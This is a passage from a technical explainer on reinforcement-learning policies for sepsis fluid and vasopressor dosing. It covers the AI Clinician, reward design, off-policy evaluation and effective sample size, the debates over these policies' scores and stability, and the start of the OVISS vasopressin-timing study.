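Patients in the same cluster can still differ in ways that affect both their treatment and their risk of death. Suppose half the patients in a cluster are in shock, and 40% of those in shock and 10% of the others die whether or not they receive a vasopressor. If doctors give the drug to 90% of the patients in shock and 10% of the others, 37% of treated patients die, compared with 13% of untreated ones. An algorithm given only the cluster will estimate that the drug nearly triples the risk of death, although in this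 example it has no effect.

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found this bias against treatment in learned policies. They reduced it by clustering patients by the combinations of measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome. Within the new clusters, patients in shock had received vasopressor doses closer to those of other patients, which suggests that the clusters captured more of what doctors were responding to.

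Newer policies usually don't use clusters. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives 48 variables directly to a neural network. Sun and Tang use a recurrent network, which updates a summary of the patient's history at every step, so its advice for a blood pressure of 65 can depend on whether the pressure is rising or falling. Both approaches are still limited to the information that was recorded.

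### Twenty-five possible treatments

At each step the AI Clinician chooses one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, which makes 25 combinations, called actions. Level 0 is a dose of zero, and the other four levels are the quartiles of the non-zero doses in the records.

| Level | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | Fluid (mL in 4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 50 |
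| 2 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 3 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 4 | Above 0.45 | Above 530 |

These levels suit ordinary intensive care better than the first hours of resuscitation. Most fluid doses in the records were small, so 600 mL and 3 L both count as level 4. The policy therefore cannot help a doctor choose between 1.5 L and 3.5 L, although hospitals and guidelines disagree about volumes in that range. It also converts all vasopressors to norepinephrine equivalents, so it can recommend more vasopressor but cannot recommend when to add vasopressin.

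The same level can also mean quite different doses in different studies. A dose of 200 mL over 4 hours is level 3 for the AI Clinician, but level 2 in a 2026 policy described below, which uses quartiles from a different selection of patients. It is level 1 for Sun and Tang, who set fixed boundaries on clinical grounds.

### The reward

The reward is the number that the policy is trained to increase. In the AI Clinician, it is +100 at the end of the record if the patient survived for 90 days, −100 if the patient died, and zero at every earlier step. This reward reflects what matters most to patients, but it provides little information about individual decisions. A patient may receive 18 treatments before the single reward, and some may have helped while others did harm.

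Researchers have therefore tried rewards that arrive earlier or contain more information. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward function as code. The function rewards a return to normal measurements, gives less weight to old measurements and penalizes heavy treatment. Tan and colleagues had a language model grade patients' discharge summaries from 1 (rapid, possibly avoidable death) to 5 (good recovery), then trained a reward to match those grades. In their analysis of past records, the resulting policy was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was similar to that under policies trained on survival.

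The choice of reward changes the recommended doses even when the records stay the same. Liu and colleagues first rewarded survival alone, then added a reward at each step if the patient's predicted risk of death fell. The average recommended fluid dose dropped from 485 to 419 mL per 4 hours. Two hospitals that trained policies on identical records could therefore get different dosing standards if they chose different rewards.

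### The value update

The value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward for a patient in state s who receives action a now and follows the policy afterwards. With rewards of +100 and −100, a value of 40 means roughly a 70% chance of survival, because 70 − 30 = 40. A common way to learn these values is to start with a guess and correct it after each recorded step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

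Here r is the reward at this step, s′ is the patient's next state, and "max" selects the action a′ with the highest current value in that state. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction. The discount factor γ, which was 0.99 in the AI Clinician, makes later rewards count slightly less.

Suppose a patient with low blood pressure receives fluid level 2 and vasopressor level 2, and the current value of that choice is 40. Four hours later the patient is in a better state, where the best action has a value of 60. The stay continues, so r is 0. With α at 0.1, the update is:

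40 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 60 − 40) = 41.94

The estimate rises because the treatment led to a more promising state. The last step has no next state, so the algorithm uses the reward of +100 or −100 instead of an estimate. As the algorithm repeats the update over thousands of stays, information about survival passes backwards from the last step to earlier decisions.

To estimate the value of clinicians' practice, the algorithm uses the next action they chose instead of the best one. If that action had a value of 30, the same update would give 40 + 0.1 × (29.7 − 40) = 38.97.

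The AI Clinician used this second kind of update to evaluate clinicians. To find its own policy, it counted how often each action led from one state to another and calculated the values from those frequencies. It then assigned each state the action with the highest value and repeated the calculation until no action changed. Counting works with 750 states but not with continuous measurements, because the exact same combination of measurements almost never recurs. Newer methods therefore train a neural network to estimate Q.

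### What the AI Clinician recommended

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the policy from different random selections of the Boston data and kept the one with the highest cautiously estimated value. For patients from other units, the policy recommended less fluid than clinicians gave and a vasopressor 30% of the time, compared with 17% in practice. Its estimated value was 84.5 on the scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for clinicians. Patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest mortality.

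That last result does not show that the recommended doses saved lives. Patients who recover easily may need doses that the policy also tends to recommend, and doctors may depart from those doses when a patient is doing badly. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend drug doses directly to patients, but they expected the approach to reduce the "huge variability in practice" by narrowing the range of choices.

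### Copying clinicians or maximising estimated survival

Imitation learning uses no reward, so a dose that preceded a death counts as much as one that preceded a recovery. For a certain kind of patient, the model might assign a 60% probability to starting norepinephrine now and a 40% probability to waiting. These probabilities estimate how often clinicians make each choice and don't show which is better.

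Value maximisation uses the outcomes, but it tends to favour treatments that rarely appear in the records. Suppose 80% of patients in a given state survive, whichever dose they receive. If doctors have used one dose 400 times, its recorded survival will be close to 80%. If they have used ten other doses only 10 times each, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of the ten shows a survival of 90% or more. An algorithm that picks the highest figure will then probably recommend a rare dose that is no better than the usual one and, in real care, might be worse. The update also carries the inflated value into its estimates for earlier states.

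Komorowski and colleagues limited this problem in the AI Clinician by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times. In 513 of the model's 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded treatments matched the recommended one. They offer this as evidence that the policy avoids rare decisions, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, the recommended action made up no more than about 5% of treatments.

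Later policies also depart from usual care. *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, a 2024 article based on 16,744 admissions, reports vasopressor choices quite different from physicians' and estimated survival up to 10.03% higher than under their care. The further a policy moves from usual care, the fewer patients in the records received treatment similar to what it recommends.

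### Keeping the policy near recorded practice

Several methods combine imitation with value maximisation. Sun and Tang use batch-constrained Q-learning, which estimates how likely clinicians were to choose each action and excludes actions whose estimated probability is below a threshold. Tan and colleagues use conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records. The resulting policy can still recommend a rare action, but only if the action's apparent advantage outweighs the penalty.

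*ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that imitates clinicians and then adjusts it. For each recorded decision, the method evaluates doses up to two levels higher or lower than the clinician's, along with the dose the policy would select. A second model forecasts the patient's response, and the method adopts an alternative only if the forecast is fairly certain and predicts a better severity score. When the clinician chose the middle level of both treatments, the two-level limit excludes none of the 25 possible actions.

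Constraints like these make extreme advice less likely but also limit how much a policy can improve on practice. If clinicians almost never use the best treatment, a strict constraint will exclude it, and loosening the constraint enough to allow it also allows rare treatments that looked good by chance. Sun and Tang found that even with batch-constrained learning, their policies' doses differed substantially from those of clinicians.

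### A language model proposes and an estimator chooses

R-LLMC, a policy described in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), uses separate models to imitate clinicians and to maximise value. The first is a language model trained to predict clinicians' actions from labelled measurements, such as a heart rate of 74 marked as normal. Every 4 hours, it assigns a probability to each of the 25 actions, and the software draws eight proposals from those probabilities. The second, a numerical model trained on survival, estimates the value of each proposal. The software sets aside proposals on which the second model's two internal estimates disagree strongly, unless that would leave none, and recommends the one with the highest estimated value.

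The number of proposals controls how far the policy can move from usual practice. If the language model gives an action a probability of 20%, the chance that the action appears at least once among eight proposals is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. For an action with a probability of 1%, the chance is 8%. The estimator can therefore turn a minority practice into the usual recommendation, but a very rare practice will seldom be among the proposals it selects from.

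Pei and colleagues trained R-LLMC on 4,043 patients from the Boston database and tested it on 500 others. On a scale from −1 (death) to +1 (survival), the policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). If that figure reflected survival alone, it would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, far more than the differences between treatment groups in ARISE FLUIDS or CLOVERS. The estimate is also fragile because off-policy evaluation gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's advice. After this weighting, the 500 patients provided only as much information as 1.9 equally weighted ones.

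The result was weaker at a second hospital, in Beijing, where the researchers kept the language model, refitted the numerical parts and tested only vasopressor levels. Among 571 patients, the estimated gain was 0.058, with a confidence interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

Most of the estimated gain came from choosing among proposals. By a second method of estimation, clinicians scored 0.567, the language model alone 0.583 and the full system 0.685. In the Boston test, proposals from a small numerical network trained on the same clinicians' choices worked at least as well as the language model's. The language model's advantage is that doctors can read its inputs. Another language model writes an explanation after the software has chosen the dose, so the explanation cannot influence the choice, but it also does not describe how the estimator made that choice.

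### What learning does to variation

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a 2023 study of how clinicians respond to advice from learned sepsis models, describes these models as intended to "standardize and improve" care. How much a policy standardises care depends on how it turns probabilities into recommendations.

Suppose hospitals A and B treat equal numbers of identical patients. Hospital A starts vasopressors early in 80% of them and hospital B in 20%, so the overall rate is 50%. The variance of a yes-or-no treatment with probability p is p(1 − p), so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Within each hospital it is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The remaining 0.09 is the variance between the hospitals, since each hospital's rate differs from the average by 0.3, and 0.3² is 0.09.

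Suppose both hospitals install a policy trained on their pooled records, and every doctor follows it. The table compares three ways of using the same 50% habit. In the last two, early treatment is the favoured option.

| Rule | Early at A | Early at B | Variance within | Variance between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Sample from the pooled habit | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
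| Choose the best of eight samples | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.004 | 0 |
| Always give the top choice | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Choosing treatments at random, at the rates pooled across hospitals, removes only the variation between hospitals. Variation within each hospital increases, so the total variance is still 0.25. At hospital A, the chance that two identical patients receive different treatments rises from 32% to 50%. A model can therefore match average practice perfectly and still leave an individual patient's treatment to chance, though no hospital would sensibly adopt such a policy.

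Always giving the top choice removes both kinds of variation, whether or not the choice is right. In imitation learning, the top choice is the most common one. If hospital A gives early vasopressors and hospital B does not, patients at both would be treated according to the practice of whichever hospital had more patients, even if the difference were slight.

*Transcendence* (2024), a theoretical paper on models trained on the choices of several experts, shows that a model that copies the experts' mix of choices cannot outperform the best expert. A model that favours their most common choice acts like a majority vote, and can outperform every expert if the majority is right often enough. Treatment decisions in hospital records are a poor basis for such a vote, because hundreds of decisions at one hospital may all follow a single local rule.

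A policy such as R-LLMC chooses the proposed treatment with the best estimated outcome. If clinicians choose each of two options half the time and the policy samples eight proposals from that pattern, the option with the better estimate will almost certainly be among them, so treatment becomes nearly uniform. This benefits patients only if that option is actually better.

### Why the learner needs variation

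An algorithm can compare two treatments only if similar patients received each of them, a condition called overlap. In every patient state, clinicians must have had some chance of choosing each action the policy might recommend. If hospitals A and B had both given early vasopressors to everyone, an algorithm could not have learned from their records whether waiting was better.

Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, and that 30% die with early vasopressors and 34% with late ones. If one hospital gives early vasopressors to 80% of its patients and the other to 20%, as they do now, the pooled records contain 1,000 patients on each treatment. The standard error of the difference in mortality is then about 2.1 percentage points, and the chance that the worse treatment looks better is about 3%. If both hospitals gave early vasopressors to 98% of patients, the records would contain only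 40 patients treated late. The standard error would be about 7.6 points, and the chance that the worse treatment looks better would rise to 30%.

A smaller true difference is also hard to detect. If the true death rates were 30% and 31%, the algorithm would choose the worse treatment about 31% of the time, even with 1,000 patients on each treatment. In those cases, a policy that always followed the algorithm's top choice would make the worse treatment standard at both hospitals.

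Unwarranted variation between hospitals can be especially useful for learning a dosing policy. When a doctor chooses a vasopressor because a patient looks worse, the choice is tied to the patient's risk of death. Treatments can be compared more fairly when the choice depends on which hospital the ambulance reached, as long as the hospitals do not also differ in their patients, staffing or other care. All the AI Clinician's training data came from one hospital, so it could learn only from differences between patients, doctors and units there.

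Evaluating sequences of treatments requires far more overlap than evaluating single decisions. With 25 actions per step, three steps allow 15,625 possible sequences, almost as many as the 17,083 admissions available to the AI Clinician. Many of those sequences make no clinical sense, but a record can have up to 18 steps, which allows far more sequences. To limit this problem, methods that estimate values step by step rely on the assumption that the recorded state contains everything relevant about the patient's past.

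Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, tested whether sepsis patients who received different treatment sequences were otherwise alike. They used a standard check that reweights patients by how likely they were to receive their treatments and then compares the groups. They do not consider existing studies statistically robust, because the studies carry a high risk of bias, or such checks are too imprecise for long treatment sequences, or both.

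If standardisation succeeded and every hospital followed the same policy, new records would also contain few alternatives for later learning methods to compare it with. Hospitals would then find it hard to detect an error in the policy, or a change in patients or drugs that made it outdated, unless they deliberately kept some variation, for example by randomising patients between two reasonable treatments.

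### How variation returns through the inputs

Hospitals that install the same policy can still treat identical patients differently if they measure or record the policy's inputs differently. Suppose two otherwise identical patients at different hospitals each have a lactate of 4.5 mmol/L, but only the first hospital measures it. When a value is missing, R-LLMC uses the patient's last recorded value or, if there is none, the median among its training patients. The second patient may therefore appear less sick and receive a lower recommended dose.

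Dose records cause similar problems. Recording norepinephrine as tartrate instead of base doubles the figure, which can move the same infusion from level 3 to level 4 on the AI Clinician's scale. The difference could also change R-LLMC's later advice, because one of its inputs is the highest vasopressor dose so far.

Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions in the database they used for testing. They excluded 331 of its 459 intensive care units because the records were too incomplete. Excluding them was reasonable for a study, but a policy meant to narrow variation nationally would also have to work in units like those.

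Dose levels can also reintroduce local habits. At the Beijing hospital, Pei and colleagues set new boundaries between vasopressor levels from local data. If level 3 means 0.2 to 0.4 µg/kg/min at one hospital and 0.1 to 0.2 at another, the same recommendation produces about twice the dose at the first. A hospital that has always given high doses will have high boundaries, so the shared policy will continue to recommend high doses there. Fixed boundaries in a common unit would prevent this, but a hospital whose usual doses nearly all fell within one or two levels would then have little variation in dose level from which to refit the policy.

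## How learned policies are scored from old records, and how far they agree

Hospital records show only how patients did under the treatment they received, so their outcomes under a new policy must be estimated. Off-policy evaluation estimates those outcomes from patients whose recorded treatment resembled the policy's advice, from a model of how patients respond to treatment, or from both. The AI Clinician's estimated value came from the first method.

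### Importance weights

Importance sampling gives each patient in the records a weight, which is a product of ratios, one for each step of the stay:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × …

Here π(a₁|s₁) is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment a₁ in state s₁, and b(a₁|s₁) is the probability that clinicians would. Suppose a stay has three steps, and at each one the policy gives the recorded treatment a probability of 0.8 and clinicians give it 0.4. The weight is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, because the policy would produce this course of treatment eight times as often as clinicians did. If a policy always gives its top choice, every other treatment has a probability of zero, so the weight is zero if even one recorded treatment differs from the policy's choice.

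The basic estimate multiplies each patient's outcome by that patient's weight, then divides the total by the number of patients. Suppose four patients have weights of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and only the first and third survive. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, the estimate is (800 − 100 + 50 − 50)/4, or 175, although the highest possible value is 100. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found that basic estimates for a sepsis policy fell outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude.

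The AI Clinician study used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead. In the example, this gives 700/10, or 70. The estimate always stays within the scale, but it is biased in small samples and can still depend on one patient. If the first patient had died, the estimate would have been −90.

Both versions assume enough overlap in the records and no unrecorded confounding. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) describes the second assumption as likely to fail in the Boston sepsis records, because doctors probably used information that the database lacks.

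Analysts must also estimate the clinicians' probabilities, and small errors multiply across the steps of a stay. If clinicians choose a treatment 50% of the time but the model estimates 40%, a 15-step stay with that error at every step gets a weight 28 times too large.

### Few stays match a policy throughout

If clinicians choose a fixed policy's action half the time, independently at each step, the probability that a 15-step stay matches the policy throughout is 0.5¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768. On average, 20,000 stays would then include fewer than one match. If clinicians choose the policy's action 80% of the time, the probability is 3.5%, and 20,000 stays would include about 700 matches. Analysts can therefore test a policy close to current practice far better than one that departs from it.

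Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about as much information as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (Σw)²/Σw²

When all patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of patients. For the four patients above it is 100/65.5, or about 1.5, because most of the information comes from the first patient.

Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned policy on 3,855 patients from the Boston database. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero, and their stays lasted 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. About 79% of patients in the full dataset survived. At that rate, a survival estimate from 25 patients has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which is far larger than any plausible benefit from better dosing.

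Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients. This is about the mildest form of standardisation possible, yet doctors depart from it so often that the records contain few complete examples. Wide variation in treatment is a reason to want a common standard, but it also makes one hard to test from old records.

Even a large dataset can have a small effective sample size. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used data from 44,894 patients to evaluate a policy for preventing blood clots after a stroke, and the effective sample size was 93.6. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

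| Policy | Patients or stays | Effective sample size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues, learned policy | 3,855 | 25 | 0.6% |
| Gottesman and colleagues, clinicians' most common action | 3,855 | 167 | 4.3% |
| Pei and colleagues, R-LLMC | 500 | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| Sun and Tang, one policy with 4-hour steps | ≈ 2,757 | 162 | 5.9% |
| *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, stroke | 44,894 | 93.6 | 0.2% |

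Gottesman and colleagues counted patients with non-zero weights. This number can be higher than the formula's figure but never lower. The stroke paper cites 10% of patients as a common minimum for a reliable estimate, and all five policies fall below it. The absolute number also matters, since 10% of 500 patients is only 50.

Sun and Tang reached their relatively high figure partly by capping large weights and by scoring a softened version of each policy, which follows the clinicians' habits 10% of the time. Over 15 steps, it would do so at least once in 79% of stays. The score is therefore not quite that of the policy a hospital would use.

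Sun and Tang also found that estimated survival was close to 100% for candidate policies with a small effective sample size and fell as that size grew. A researcher who picks the policy with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one whose estimate is based on very few patients. Sun and Tang avoided this by requiring a minimum effective sample size, but they had to set it by hand because no standard exists.

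### Estimates from a model of outcomes

Fitted Q evaluation trains a model to predict the eventual outcome from a patient's state and treatment. It uses the value update described earlier, but sets the next action to the one the policy would choose. Every recorded step contributes, even if the patient's later treatment departed from the policy.

Fitted Q evaluation assumes that the recorded state is complete and that its model correctly estimates the value of treatments clinicians rarely gave. If the model is wrong about those treatments, the confidence interval may not reflect the error. For one of Sun and Tang's policies, the method estimated survival at 95.30%, which is below the published 95% confidence interval of 95.37% to 95.66%.

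Model-based estimates can also be far too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues used a model of how patients move between states to estimate the value of a learned policy, and got about 70. Because they discounted later rewards by 5% per step, the value would have been only about 51 even if every patient had survived a stay of average length.

Policies can also be scored on simulated patients. Wu and colleagues score ClinSDT this way, using a learned forecaster to predict how patients respond to its doses. The same forecaster selected the alternative doses used to train ClinSDT. If the forecaster wrongly predicts that a higher dose improves the severity score, the policy will learn to give that dose and then be rated better for giving it.

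Doubly robust estimates combine a model with importance weights. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of patients would survive under the policy, but weighted survival among patients whose treatment matched the policy was 6 percentage points lower than the model predicted. The doubly robust estimate subtracts that error, giving 74%. In large samples, it is correct if either the model or the estimated probabilities of clinicians' treatment choices are correct, provided there is overlap and no unrecorded confounding. With few matching patients, the correction is mostly noise, and *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that the method still depends on the effective sample size.

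Researchers often compare the two estimates as a check. In the stroke study, they differed by 0.055, which exceeded the study's limit of 0.02. After the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding, the gap fell to 0.007. Agreement is limited evidence, because both estimates use the same recorded variables and would share any error caused by a missing variable. For R-LLMC, Pei and colleagues report that fitted Q evaluation agreed with the doubly robust estimate, even though the effective sample size was only 1.9.

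### The dispute over the AI Clinician's score

The AI Clinician's original article also estimated the value of a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the original article's 500 runs. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had found the same with one weighted method.

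Suppose, for example, that 900 mildly ill patients receive no treatment and 5% of them die, while 100 severely ill patients all receive treatment and 40% die. Overall mortality is 8.5%. The estimate for never treating anyone uses only the 900 untreated patients, so it is 5%. If doctors had left one severely ill patient untreated, that patient would have a weight of 100 and represent all 100 severely ill patients. The estimate would then be 14.5% if the patient died and 4.5% if the patient survived.

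Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician's score has the same flaw. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the clinicians' score, but it hardly affects the policy's score if the policy would have treated that patient differently.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the score for never treating is misleading, because it reflects only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician was not strongly affected by this bias, since it would then mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommends vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them.

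This answers the objection only in the extreme case. The AI Clinician learned its doses from a model of how patients' states change, and its developers used importance sampling only to choose among finished versions and to score them, so a biased score would not necessarily show up in the doses. The score can leave out very sick patients whenever the policy departs from their usual care, whether it recommends more treatment or less.

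The reply also included a check of the underlying model. In 2.5 million simulated stays that followed the clinicians' choices, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in reality. This supports the model's predictions for usual treatment, but it doesn't test its predictions for doses that clinicians seldom gave.

Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician from 5,366 patients who had received both fluid and a vasopressor, using 1-hour steps. For one patient they plotted, it recommended no treatment during a 15-hour period, although mean arterial pressure (MAP) was below 65 mm Hg for much of that time. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that a single case proves little. They also noted that the patient's own doctors had accepted a MAP of 50 mm Hg for more than 10 hours with little or no increase in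 vasopressor dose. The example shows that this kind of method can produce dangerous advice, but it does not show that the AI Clinician did so.

The finding that patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest mortality is weaker still. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment, and all three had a similar U shape. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the graph's scale, so small gaps between given and recommended doses mainly identified healthier patients, who had received little treatment. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another problem with their graph, which was that it averaged each patient's gaps, so someone who received 1 L too much and later 1 L too little counted as having received exactly the recommended doses.

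### Same records, different advice

Even a reliable score would not make care more uniform if each hospital's policy recommended different treatments. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on 26% of treatments. When they used 200 clusters instead, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%.

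Choosing at random among 25 equally likely treatments would give 4% agreement. These figures somewhat exaggerate the clinical disagreement, because two adjacent dose levels count as different even if the doses are nearly equal. The clustering was also deliberately simple. Still, the runs used the same patients and algorithm, so neither patients nor medical opinion can explain the differences.

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) reported the most detailed test in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* They trained neural-network policies on 7,956 patients from the Boston database and changed one design choice at a time. Their standard version used 1-hour steps, included past doses in the patient's state and rewarded a fall in the predicted risk of death.

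| Change to the standard version | Effect on recommendations |
|---|---|
| Leave out past doses | Vasopressor dosing 1.6–1.8 times as high, fluid 1.7–3.1 times |
| Use 4-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluid alone 34% less often |
| Reward longer-term outcomes | More high fluid doses (with one setting, the maximum 40% of the time) |
| Summarise the patient's history with a different network | Fluid significantly more often |
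| Change the random seed | Different mix of vasopressor doses |

Only the first of these results points to a clearly better choice. Doctors give less to patients who have already had a lot of treatment, and those patients also tend to do worse. A policy that ignores past doses can therefore mistake the harm of earlier treatment for a benefit of giving more. Without data on past doses, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every step, which Lu and colleagues call obviously harmful. They note that three earlier sepsis policies also left out past doses.

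The choice of network is harder to justify. Lu and colleagues compared two standard designs for summarising a sequence, and there is no medical reason to prefer either. The choice also changed the effect of other decisions. For example, 4-hour steps led to more high vasopressor doses with one network and more high fluid doses with the other.

The random seed, which sets the network's starting values, has no medical meaning. Policies with different seeds had similar estimated values but different mixes of vasopressor doses, so the estimates gave no reason to prefer one policy. Lu and colleagues compared only how often each policy chose each treatment, which can hide disagreement. Two policies could both recommend vasopressors for 30% of patients but choose different patients.

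If every hospital trained its own policy, treatment could vary with the software version instead of the doctor. Installing one version everywhere would make care uniform, but the standard dose might then depend on the random seed used in training.

### Time steps and the order of events

The length of the time step can change a policy's score as well as its advice. Sun and Tang tested their policies on records divided into steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The table shows the results for policies trained with 4-hour steps. Sun and Tang selected a policy separately for each test, so the rows do not all describe the same policy. With their reward, each value can be read as a survival percentage. The clinicians' value was 94.1.

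| Steps in test records | Weighted importance sampling (95% CI) | Fitted Q evaluation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97.6 (94.0 to 99.4) | 94.1 | 26 |
| 2 hours | 91.4 (85.9 to 95.9) | 95.4 | 45 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 (92.5 to 96.7) | 95.3 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 92.7 (90.7 to 94.8) | 96.7 | 311 |

Taken at face value, the first row means the policy would cut mortality from 5.9% to 2.4%, and the second row means it would raise mortality to 8.6%. All four intervals from importance sampling include the clinicians' value, so none of these results establishes a benefit or a harm. The two methods also rank the tests differently. Importance sampling gives its highest value with 1-hour records, but fitted Q evaluation gives its lowest value with those records.

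Long time steps can also make it hard to tell cause from effect. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses and then recovers on a vasopressor within a single four-hour step. The step's summary may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, so an algorithm could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Lu and colleagues avoided this by moving any measurement taken after a treatment into the next step. Sun and Tang paired each patient's state with the treatment given in the following step.

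Researchers can measure this kind of damage by letting a policy treat simulated patients. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested policies on a simple navigation task and in a diabetes simulator. Policies learned from records cut into fixed intervals performed significantly worse when put to use. The paper proposes three causes: the intervals create sequences of events that never happened, they distort what the policy learns about timing, and errors build up in unfamiliar situations.

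Standard off-policy scores sometimes missed the decline. A related simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, concludes that these scores cannot detect the problem when the test records are divided in the same way as the training records. Neither study simulated sepsis, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But most sepsis policies are trained and tested on the same 4-hour steps, so these scores would not reveal the problem.

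### Checks before a policy becomes a standard

A basic check of stability is to train, say, 20 versions of a policy with different random seeds and compare their recommendations for the same patients. This is easier than comparing hospitals because researchers don't need to adjust for differences in illness. They should measure disagreement in millilitres and micrograms as well as in dose levels, since the top fluid level covers a wide range of volumes.

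The 34-hospital study described earlier suggests that, for similar patients, hospitals' average fluid volumes over 24 hours vary with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 L. If versions of a policy differed by more than that for the same patient, hospitals that installed different versions could differ more in how much fluid they give than they do now.

Researchers could repeat the comparison with different step lengths, and with policies trained separately at several hospitals. Agreement between hospitals would be especially informative, because advice that reflects one hospital's rule is unlikely to reappear at another with different rules. Researchers would first need to convert the doses to common units, or a difference in whether norepinephrine was recorded as base or salt could look like a difference in advice.

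Policies can also agree because they share an error. Both networks that Lu and colleagues compared were 5 to 7 times as likely as physicians to give vasopressors to patients with a SOFA score below 5, who are less severely ill. Another check is to change a single measurement, such as lactate, and see whether the advice changes in a sensible direction. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes such audits and finds that a standard measure of prediction error fails to detect models that copy the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients.

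The software could withhold advice where versions of the policy disagree. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for situations in which policies broadly agree, then having clinicians review the shared advice and epidemiologists estimate its effects with more stable methods. This would produce rules for those situations instead of a complete dosing policy.

The software could also withhold advice where overlap is low. If it gave advice only when clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time, the AI Clinician would give none in 237 of its 750 patient states, leaving variation in those states unchanged. Even 5% is a lenient threshold, since a policy whose recommendations all only just exceeded it would almost never match the treatment given over a whole stay.

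A policy that accepts more than one treatment is easier to test. Suppose clinicians choose the top recommendation 50% of the time and a second option 30% of the time. If the policy allows both, in the proportions clinicians use them, about 700 of 20,000 15-step stays match it throughout. Fewer than one would match if it allowed only the top recommendation. Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies of this kind, with the doctor making the final choice. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, not for discovering new treatments. Care under such a policy is less uniform than under a single recommendation, because doctors who follow it can still treat identical patients differently.

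## A learned rule for starting vasopressin, tested on records from 232 hospitals

Hospitals add vasopressin to norepinephrine at very different points, and guidelines give no firm norepinephrine dose at which to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy for this single decision. Their study, OVISS, drew on the records of 14,453 patients with septic shock, all already receiving norepinephrine, at 232 American hospitals.

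### One decision an hour

Kalimouttou and colleagues derived the rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals between 2012 and 2023. They set aside another 628 patients from those hospitals for a first test, and ran the main tests on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. They divided each stay into 1-hour steps, for up to 120 hours after shock began. At each step, the rule uses the patient's baseline characteristics and 14 regularly updated items, such as blood pressure and lactate, to recommend either starting vasopressin now or continuing without it. It does not recommend a dose or a time to stop the drug.

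A rule that covers only when to start vasopressin is easier to test than a full dosing policy because it allows fewer courses of treatment. Over 120 hourly steps, a patient can start the drug in any one hour or never, which gives 121 possible courses. A policy with 25 actions at each step allows 625 courses after two steps.

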